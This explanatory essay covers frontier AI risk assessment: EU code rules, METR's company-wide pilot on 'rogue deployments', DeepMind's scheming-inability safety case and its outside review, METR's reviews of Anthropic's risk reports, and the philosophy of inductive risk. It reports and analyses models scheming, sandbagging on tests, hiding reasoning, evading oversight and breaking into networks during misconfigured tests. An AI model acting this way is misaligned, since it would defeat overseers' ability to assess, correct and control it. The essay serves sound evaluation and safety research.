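A fourfold margin is therefore enough for a six-month interval at the slower pace but not at the faster one. Writing and publishing the report lengthens the interval. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September testers were working on GPT-6 Astra, which later broke into a network that Sol had never broken into. Testing every six months, starting with Sol, would have missed the change.

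Besides scheduled updates, the code requires developers to update a report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing for each answer, a serious incident or near miss, and better evaluation methods. Better methods can undermine an old result even if the model has not changed. A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

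Developers must also say in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their reasons for accepting the risk. This is probably more useful than an expiry date, because an outsider can check whether a condition has come true. A developer might write that its case fails if anyone gets the model to complete a certain task with better tools. But developers can list only the conditions that occur to them, and in February Anthropic had not thought of its contractor platforms.

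### When is a new model similar to an old one?

A developer that releases many models may want to rely on tests of an earlier one. The EU code permits this if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code came out or have been through the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the regulator. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The first option allows older models that never went through the code's assessment, so the evidence that a reference model is safe may be little more than a period of use.

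A developer that can show similarity can skip the six-monthly update and evaluation by independent outsiders, and it need not offer outside researchers free access for monitoring after release. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, similarity depends in part on comparable benchmark scores.

Overall scores can miss an important difference between two models. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, with wide error bars, and thezvi equates that gap with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3, which suggests a considerable difference in the ability most relevant to automated AI research. Saturated tests cannot separate two models at all, and Anthropic says that its clearest evaluations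 no longer register gains.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts a new model as similar if it scores within two percentage points of the last one. After ten releases, the newest model could score 20 points above the only one that was thoroughly tested, even though each comparison was fair. Developers can avoid this by always comparing new models with the fully tested one. A similarity rule also relies on progress between models being slow and on the chosen tests detecting any faster change. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could say how similar two programs are, and the same doubt applies to AI models.

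### Testing the company instead of the release

All of these methods work poorly if the first thorough test comes just before public release. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months on the company's own code and computers. During that time, a misaligned model could tamper with that code or with the training of its successors, and thieves could steal the model. For a model like Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, the release test might never happen. Anthropic has a review process for models before internal use, but outsiders seldom see such reviews as they happen.

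METR therefore argues that assessment should not wait for a release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR assessed each company as a whole, asking whether its AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to find and stop them.

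An assessment of a whole company covers whatever models are in use, regardless of their names. It can also examine company-wide monitoring and security. Anthropic's missing filters were a failure at this level, although METR's pilot concerned misaligned agents and was not designed to find gaps in biological safeguards.

The pilot's conclusion also covered a short period, the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining a rogue deployment in the following months. Its finding that they could not make such deployments robust might therefore be out of date before the next assessment, which it tentatively planned for late in the year. More frequent assessments would help, but METR depends on the companies' cooperation. It let them leave the pilot without an announcement and remove non-public information about themselves, and it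 says that the need for good working relationships affected some of its judgements.

### What monitoring after release adds

Once a model is on sale, the developer can monitor the configuration people actually use, with its current prompt, tools and safeguards. Monitoring can also catch failures too rare for any practical test to find. With a million uses a day, a harmful answer that occurs once in 100,000 uses should appear about ten times daily, whereas a test of 520 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

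Under the EU code, developers should collect such evidence and use it when deciding whether a report needs updating. Suggested methods include incident forms, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers should also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders can then keep testing the model after release, with newer tools and larger budgets than anyone had then.

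A developer can monitor only what it records. It cannot see the conversations of people who download a model and run it on their own machines, and Anthropic could not review its contractors' traffic as it happened because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. Someone also has to read the records. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and the company noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its transcripts. When harms are frequent and minor, a developer that discovers a fault late can still correct it before most of the damage occurs, but late discovery is not enough when a single occurrence is unacceptable.

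## Can test results be combined into a convincing argument that risk is low?

A single test can seldom show that a model's risk is low, but a developer can combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before AI developers took up the idea.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

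*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a typical safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot break into a defended company network on its own". Evidence is a result or record that people can trust, such as a score on a cyber range. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The person writing the safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

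Test reports often leave out the argument that connects their results to a conclusion about risk. For the invented coding assistant, a safety case would have to justify every step from 3 flags in 50 tasks to a claim about defended company networks. Reviewers can then challenge each step separately. A reason to doubt a step is called a "defeater", and the author has to answer it or openly accept the remaining risk.

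Besides test scores, the evidence can include comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, records of real use, formal proofs, simulations and studies of a model's internal workings, all of which Lee and colleagues list. Using several kinds helps because they tend to go wrong in different ways. Suppose that a harmless model always looks harmless, while a dangerous one has a one-in-three chance of looking harmless in each of three checks: a hacking test, a review of records of its use, and a study of its internal workings. One reassuring result then cuts the odds of danger threefold, and all three cut them 27-fold if the errors are independent. If a dangerous model that passes one check always passes the others, the second and third results add no evidence.

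The remaining doubt also depends on whether the argument needs all of its claims to be true or only one. A developer might identify eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe and argue that none will happen. If it has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about each, its chance of being wrong about at least one could be as high as 16 per cent. When either of two claims would be enough to support the argument, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that both are false is only 1 per cent. It can still be 10 per cent if one mistake would make both claims false.

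Lee and colleagues think the traditional approach fits aircraft better than AI. Engineers build an aircraft part to a specification, list the ways it can fail, and test it. Their safety argument holds until someone changes the design. An AI developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and often has no agreed right answers to grade it against. The developer may also update the model without telling the companies that build products on it. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely less on deduction and more on statistics and comparison, and someone has to keep revising it.

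### DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had goals that its developer did not intend. This is easier to argue than that the model's goals are good. As Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set it out in their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

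1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching it. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

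Only the second premise depends on tests, which used tasks as proxies for the real abilities. DeepMind cited earlier research and its own threat analysis for the first premise, including a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

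The case holds if the model lacks either ability, so it has some protection against a bad test. If DeepMind had underestimated the model's stealth, the case would still hold as long as it was right about the model's situational awareness. But sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests at once. Sandbagging well takes some of both abilities, so low scores are good evidence about a model that is weak in both, but a model that is strong in both could have scored low on purpose. A developer could answer that abilities grow gradually, so some earlier model would have been caught hiding its abilities clumsily before a later one could do it well. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence from the earlier models.

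### What the outside review found

Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the group would not just adopt the first opinion it heard. The team then checked the scope and logic, worked out ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the test results. It also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case fails.

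The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset authors' tendency to look for support for their own conclusions. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not give a balanced estimate of the risk. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or only published it as research. Some of the faults they list are departures from the rules of their chosen method, Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. People who prefer another method may not mind those faults, but the most important criticisms don't depend on Assurance 2.0.

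The most damaging objection concerns the first premise, DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found exceptions. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company needed stealth to cause this harm, because they had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed.

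Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case is about deliberate harm. A defender of the case could say that deliberate harm is harder, because a scheming model has to get a particular harmful change past the reviewers, while an accident needs only bad luck. Getting that change through would take some skill, but probably less than the best human saboteurs have. A model that can pass off a harmful change as an honest mistake has little else to hide, and it may get another chance if somebody catches the mistake.

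DeepMind's case does not define severe harm, so it is unclear whether the two incidents count. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which ones qualify. Barrett and colleagues defined them as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's update meets that definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of $1 billion, so only one of the reviewers' two main counterexamples works by their own standard. Perhaps neither works under DeepMind's vaguer description. DeepMind could defend the premise by setting a very high bar for severity, but the case would then cover fewer of the harms that people worry about.

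The second premise has weaker support than it appears from the scores. The reviewers applied the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio to each set of results, but gave their answers in words because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that it lacks such stealth in real use. Their findings on situational awareness were the same. The two people who did this work valued the exercise but found its output of little direct use.

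Barrett and colleagues also found no adequate argument that tests of behaviour are enough. The tests show what the model did on certain tasks, but the safety case depends on the model lacking an ability. To infer that from the tests, DeepMind would have to rule out sandbagging, show that its narrow set of awareness tasks covers the ability, and account for tools and memory that the model might have in use but not in testing. The reviewers doubt that more tests of this kind could ever be enough. In their view, behavioural tests alone cannot justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands the system's inner workings.

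Companies in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices must provide evidence about how they operate as well as tests of their products, and the reviewers want the same for AI. Anthropic's contractor platforms had no filters for eleven months. This supports the reviewers' position, because no test of the model would have found that fault.

DeepMind also left the scope of its case unclear. It wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use by a research team or across a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Gmail. Nor did it say what observation would make the case invalid. The case will probably become invalid eventually, because DeepMind has commercial reasons to give its models some of the abilities it says they lack. For example, an assistant that understands its own situation is more useful.

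Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review does not mention any response from the company to the criticisms. The reviewers praise the case for being unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They could find these faults because DeepMind had written its argument down, which many developers have not done.

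### Five reviews of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic published a similar argument in October 2025. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called it the first time that a model developer had made something like a safety case for a model, although DeepMind's case dates from the same year. METR reviewed that argument and four later ones:

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | What METR had access to | Anthropic's rights over METR's text |
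|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | Review before publication; it made no changes |
| March 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report and other non-public material | None mentioned in METR's summary |
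| May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research is very low | Non-public material, including some from an earlier review | None mentioned in METR's summary |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low | Internal version of the report only | Veto and redaction; it used neither |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Internal version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction of non-public information |

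These conclusions describe risk in words that have no agreed scale. METR's first review calls the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment, so it is hard to say how much more risk "low" means than "very low".

### October 2025 to May 2026

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It covered nine routes, such as poisoning the training data of future models or influencing decisions inside a government. Three general claims supported the conclusion that the risk was very low. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation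 to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the first claim and mostly agrees with the other two. METR's main doubt was that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned aims out of its written reasoning without ever planning to. It might also recognise tests without mentioning them. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's conduct would be weaker evidence than the company thought. METR considered this unlikely, and thought it would not create a significant risk in such a limited model. In METR's view, even a model that could reliably do hour-long software tasks would probably be far too weak for serious sabotage.

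The review also improved the report. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to make its reasoning look innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's objections fell from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, largely because Anthropic dealt with many of them. But METR had to take much on trust. It wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one such interview when it published.

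By March 2026 METR had more doubts. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relied on experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment, and the claim that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment assessment. It also knew of minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, which suggested the assessment might have missed more.

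METR's full review, METR (2026), filled some of the gap with its own measurement of the model's time horizon and with early results from unreleased tests. METR also gave weight to Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and said it would otherwise have been less confident.

The third review, in May, came close to rejecting Anthropic's argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, and its main evidence was the survey of 16 of its staff. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 15 remaining people had answered "no", the result would be consistent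 with up to 18 per cent of similar staff disagreeing. More answers would reduce that uncertainty but would not make the staff better judges, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but probably would not have done so on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out: its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR updated its review but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

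### August 2026 and the claim about hidden abilities

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, found that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

The argument about misalignment was now much more explicit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic divided the main risk into three parts: misalignment that it already knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear in most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in certain ones. For each part, the expected harm is roughly

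chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that nobody stops it

and the total is the sum of the three. Different factors keep each part small. Anthropic has seen misalignment of the first kind, so the argument relies on its doing little harm and on people being able to stop it. For the second, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that people would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends on such misalignment being very unlikely in the first place. For the third, part of the argument is that current models are not capable enough to do everything that a catastrophe would require.

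Nearly all of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and restrain them. If that claim is true, the absence of visible misconduct is good evidence that no misconduct is occurring, but if it is false, several of the factors are too low at once.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that Anthropic's evidence puts the chance of unknown, widespread misalignment at 1 per cent and the chance that nobody would stop it at 30 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 per cent. But suppose that both figures assume that the model has no strong covert capabilities, and that without this assumption they would be 20 and 80 per cent, which gives 16 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance that the assumption is wrong, the overall figure is

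0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 16% = 1.87%

This is about six times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the case in which the assumption fails. More tests that share the same assumption would hardly lower it. Anthropic acknowledges the problem, and the first limitation it lists for the argument is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Such a veto normally makes a favourable review less informative, since readers might never see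 an unfavourable one, but Anthropic allowed this review despite its severe criticism. METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

### November 2026 and the missing evidence

The fifth review had much better access. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

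With this evidence, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to come before the danger, so a model can cross it without being dangerous, but crossing it would mean that Anthropic had a smaller margin than its report implied.

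Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR published its main findings in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose which findings depended on redacted information. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. No second group of experts has seen that evidence, and one might interpret it differently.

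McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concern METR. The second reason is serious and applies to many safety cases, since explaining why a model can't yet do something dangerous may also reveal what the model lacks. But one sceptic of fast AI progress, quoted in Mother Jones, complained that the report "is missing too much". For such cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the developer states that the evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted reviewers. METR's arrangement largely follows this advice, but everyone else has to trust METR's judgement where the evidence is most open to interpretation.

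The "low" rating did not settle whether later models had crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts that misalignment risk was still low in November but objects to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. A reader's comment on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the threshold as progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, but the estimate is very uncertain and concerned an internal model somewhat different from Mythos 5.2. It doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it is too close to the threshold to rule that out with confidence. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence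 suggested that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### Why the same evidence supports less as models improve

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk in all five reviews, but its criticism of the evidence became harsher over the first four. It had three significant objections in October 2025, found several claims weak in March 2026, and called the evidence inadequate in May and far from adequate in October. A reviewer can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. But someone who hears only that METR agreed may think the safety case persuaded it, when much of the support came from outside the case.

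The most important outside support was that the models were too limited to do great harm. If people already have good reason to think a model is too weak, a risk report needs to add very little. Suppose they put the odds that a model could carry out serious sabotage at 1 to 999, and the report's evidence halves those odds. The chance falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. For a stronger model, they might start at 1 to 19. The same evidence would then lower the chance from 5 to about 2.6 per cent, roughly fifty times the weak model's figure. To reach 0.05 per cent, the evidence would have to cut the odds about a hundredfold.

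Models have improved in this way. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks of more than tens of minutes, and by November 2026 METR put the horizon of the best models at about a working week. The two figures are not directly comparable, but an argument based on Opus 4's weakness clearly does not apply to the newer models. METR expected this problem and recommended in its first review that Anthropic find ways to set upper limits on the abilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

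The second support, weeks of public use without a major incident, is better evidence about what a model can do than about rare harms. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate a whole field of research, one of its many users would probably have discovered this. But a model that would cause a catastrophe once a year on average has about a 92 per cent chance of causing none in its first month. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would look harmless for even longer.

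A record can also look clean because nobody has found the incidents yet. One of the four break-ins during misconfigured tests happened in January, before METR's March review, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic discovered this only in August 2026. METR therefore could not have taken it into account, though it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

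Replacing these supports will require evidence that still works for a strong model. METR has suggested that Anthropic predict a new model's performance before testing it, so that surprises become visible. It has also suggested checking whether tests can catch models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, with subtler and rarer faults than the ones Anthropic had tried. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence is critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the field is not ready for formal audits, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The August report is more structured than its predecessors, but many of its claims describe something as "unlikely" or "low", and it is hard to say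 what observation would prove such a claim false.

Evidence from public use also comes too late for the decision to release a model. METR could use the weeks after Opus 4.6 came out as evidence because Anthropic had already released the model when METR reviewed it. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such evidence, and it will never get any if it keeps the model for its own researchers, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

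## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

METR agreed with Anthropic five times that a risk was low or very low. Even if everyone had agreed with them and put the same number on the risk, they could still have disagreed about whether Anthropic should release its models, because people weigh possible harm against benefit differently.

### One estimate, two decisions

A simple rule is to deploy a system only if

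probability of the loss × size of the loss < benefit

Suppose testers estimate a 0.1 per cent chance that releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe, and two people accept that estimate. The bolder one thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the benefit is good, while the more cautious one thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad.

| Loss compared with benefit | Expected loss at 0.1% | Decision | Highest probability this person would accept |
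|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (bolder person) | 0.1 times the benefit | Deploy | 1% |
| 1,000 times | Equal to the benefit | Undecided | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times (cautious person) | 10 times the benefit | Do not deploy | 0.01% |

Both people have read the evidence correctly, and a more precise estimate of 0.1 per cent would not end their disagreement. Further tests would end it only if they moved the estimate below 0.01 per cent, where both would deploy, or above 1 per cent, where both would refuse. Measurement can therefore settle a decision when the risk is very high or very low by everyone's standards.

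The rule is open to dispute because it averages over good and bad outcomes. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that when nobody can assign probabilities, people should choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Both people would then refuse to deploy, since the most they could lose by holding the model back is its benefit. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Wald's rule too pessimistic for general use, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what people fear. But he thought extreme caution makes sense in some decisions, and admitted that he could not say which.

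It also matters who gains and who loses. Suppose the cautious person is right about the size of the loss. The developer receives a fifth of the benefit but would bear only a thousandth of the loss, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Its expected loss is then 0.1 per cent × 0.001 × 10,000, or 0.01 times the total benefit, while its gain is 0.2 times the total benefit. The developer would profit from a release whose expected harm to everyone is ten times the benefit, even if it estimated the risk honestly.

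### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't just report what they find and leave all value judgments to other people. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want a high probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, and a lower one before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

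Safety engineers work on the same principle. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how car engineers grade a hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and how well anyone can control it. Hazards with worse grades require more rigorous evidence.

The 95 per cent confidence level behind the rule of three is also a choice of this kind, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. At 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and 520 refusals in a row put the upper limit on a model's harm rate at 0.88 per cent instead of 0.57. A developer who had to show a rate below 0.7 per cent would therefore pass at 95 per cent confidence and fail at 99 per cent with the same 520 answers.

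Jeffrey thought that if, as Rudner argued, accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences of a mistake, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because the consequences depend on what people use them for. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus may be good enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. If the scientist makes one decision about the batch, it will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would make the vet reject vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposed giving both of them the probability and letting each decide. The scientist could also make a separate decision for each use.

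Jeffrey's argument is a good one against a single verdict on a general-purpose model. A student who checks every answer can tolerate a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but a hospital perhaps cannot. The argument works less well for the decision to release a model. The doctor and the vet each choose for their own patient, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights chooses for everybody, including people who will never use it. Somebody has to make that decision once, on one standard, which is much closer to Rudner's examples. Jeffrey's argument does not settle who that should be.

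Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that it does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving the probability that they are true.

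*The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (Steele 2012) tried to repair Rudner's answer by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist can hold a degree of belief without deciding to, but an adviser who publishes one has to choose when to stop checking it and how much of the remaining doubt to report, and other people will act on the result. This version of the objection seems strong when applied to measurement bodies, which exist to publish. But it does not follow that they must also choose how much risk is acceptable. A tester who checks a figure twice because lives depend on it has made a value judgement about the checking, and people who disagree about what to do with the figure can still use it.

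### Values inside the measurement

Isaac Levi gave a different reply to Rudner in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, he argued that scientists commit to their profession's standards when they join it. If a field rejects hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, its members can apply that level without weighing harms each time, though someone may have weighed them when the field set the standard.

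Levi's reply depends on a field having settled standards, and AI testing has few. Testers have not agreed on how much computing power to allow a model, or on how to count an attempt in which it cheats. Each measurement body therefore makes choices that shared standards would already settle in an older field.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows how much such choices can matter. Its main example is a study published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, which tested whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats and which regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts who examined them in 1990 disagreed so often that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer protects the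 public but may impose needless costs on industry, while counting them all as harmless spares industry those costs but may endanger the public. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally stop pathologists from favouring either side, but the higher doses had damaged the livers in ways they could recognise under the microscope.

Rats given the lowest dose of dioxin did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none, and some scientists concluded that dioxin has a safe dose. Others pointed out that there were only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal an increase of one percentage point, which would be serious in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. Larger studies would have left less room for disagreement, but even one with 200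 rats cost about $3 million.

METR had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A tester who chooses one rule may understate or overstate a dangerous ability, and should consider which mistake would do more harm. METR published the results under three rules so readers could choose for themselves. The pathologists could have done something similar by reporting two counts, one that treated every doubtful slide as cancer and one that treated them all as harmless.

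This partly answers Douglas, and it works well when a result depends on one or two disputed choices. But testers make dozens of choices, and a range wide enough to cover all of them might be too wide to be useful.

In Douglas's account, values help scientists choose which error to risk, but they never count as evidence that something is true. They also matter less as the evidence improves. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, so people's views of cyber security could make little difference to the conclusion that the model can break into that network.

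### What "low" means to a reader

Betz argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can avoid value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments and attaches a range of probabilities to each of its standard phrases. According to Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, "unlikely" means 0 to 33 per cent, "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0 to 1 per cent.

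Broad categories have the advantage of limiting how much the values behind modeling choices influence what the panel reports. Parker points out that changing a choice in a climate model will alter a precise probability but will often leave a finding in the same category. Reporting a precise figure may also overstate how much anybody knows.

But someone has to decide where the categories begin and end. If testers described the 0.1 per cent risk from the release example as "exceptionally unlikely", the bolder person, who accepts anything below 1 per cent, could act on the phrase alone, but the cautious person, whose limit is 0.01 per cent, would learn almost nothing from it. A scale that works for rainfall can be far too coarse for catastrophes, and the choice of categories partly determines which readers can use the result.

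*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, objects that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Parker also describes an older objection, without necessarily endorsing it: any estimate is somewhat uncertain, so an adviser who offers even a broad one has implicitly judged that the remaining doubt does not justify withholding it.

Readers can also misinterpret probability phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to put numbers on the phrases in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The answers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when people had the ranges in front of them.

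The labels in AI risk reports have no agreed ranges, so they are less informative than the panel's. If Anthropic's "low" meant anything under 1 per cent, the cautious person would have to oppose release, but could support it if "low" meant under 0.01 per cent.

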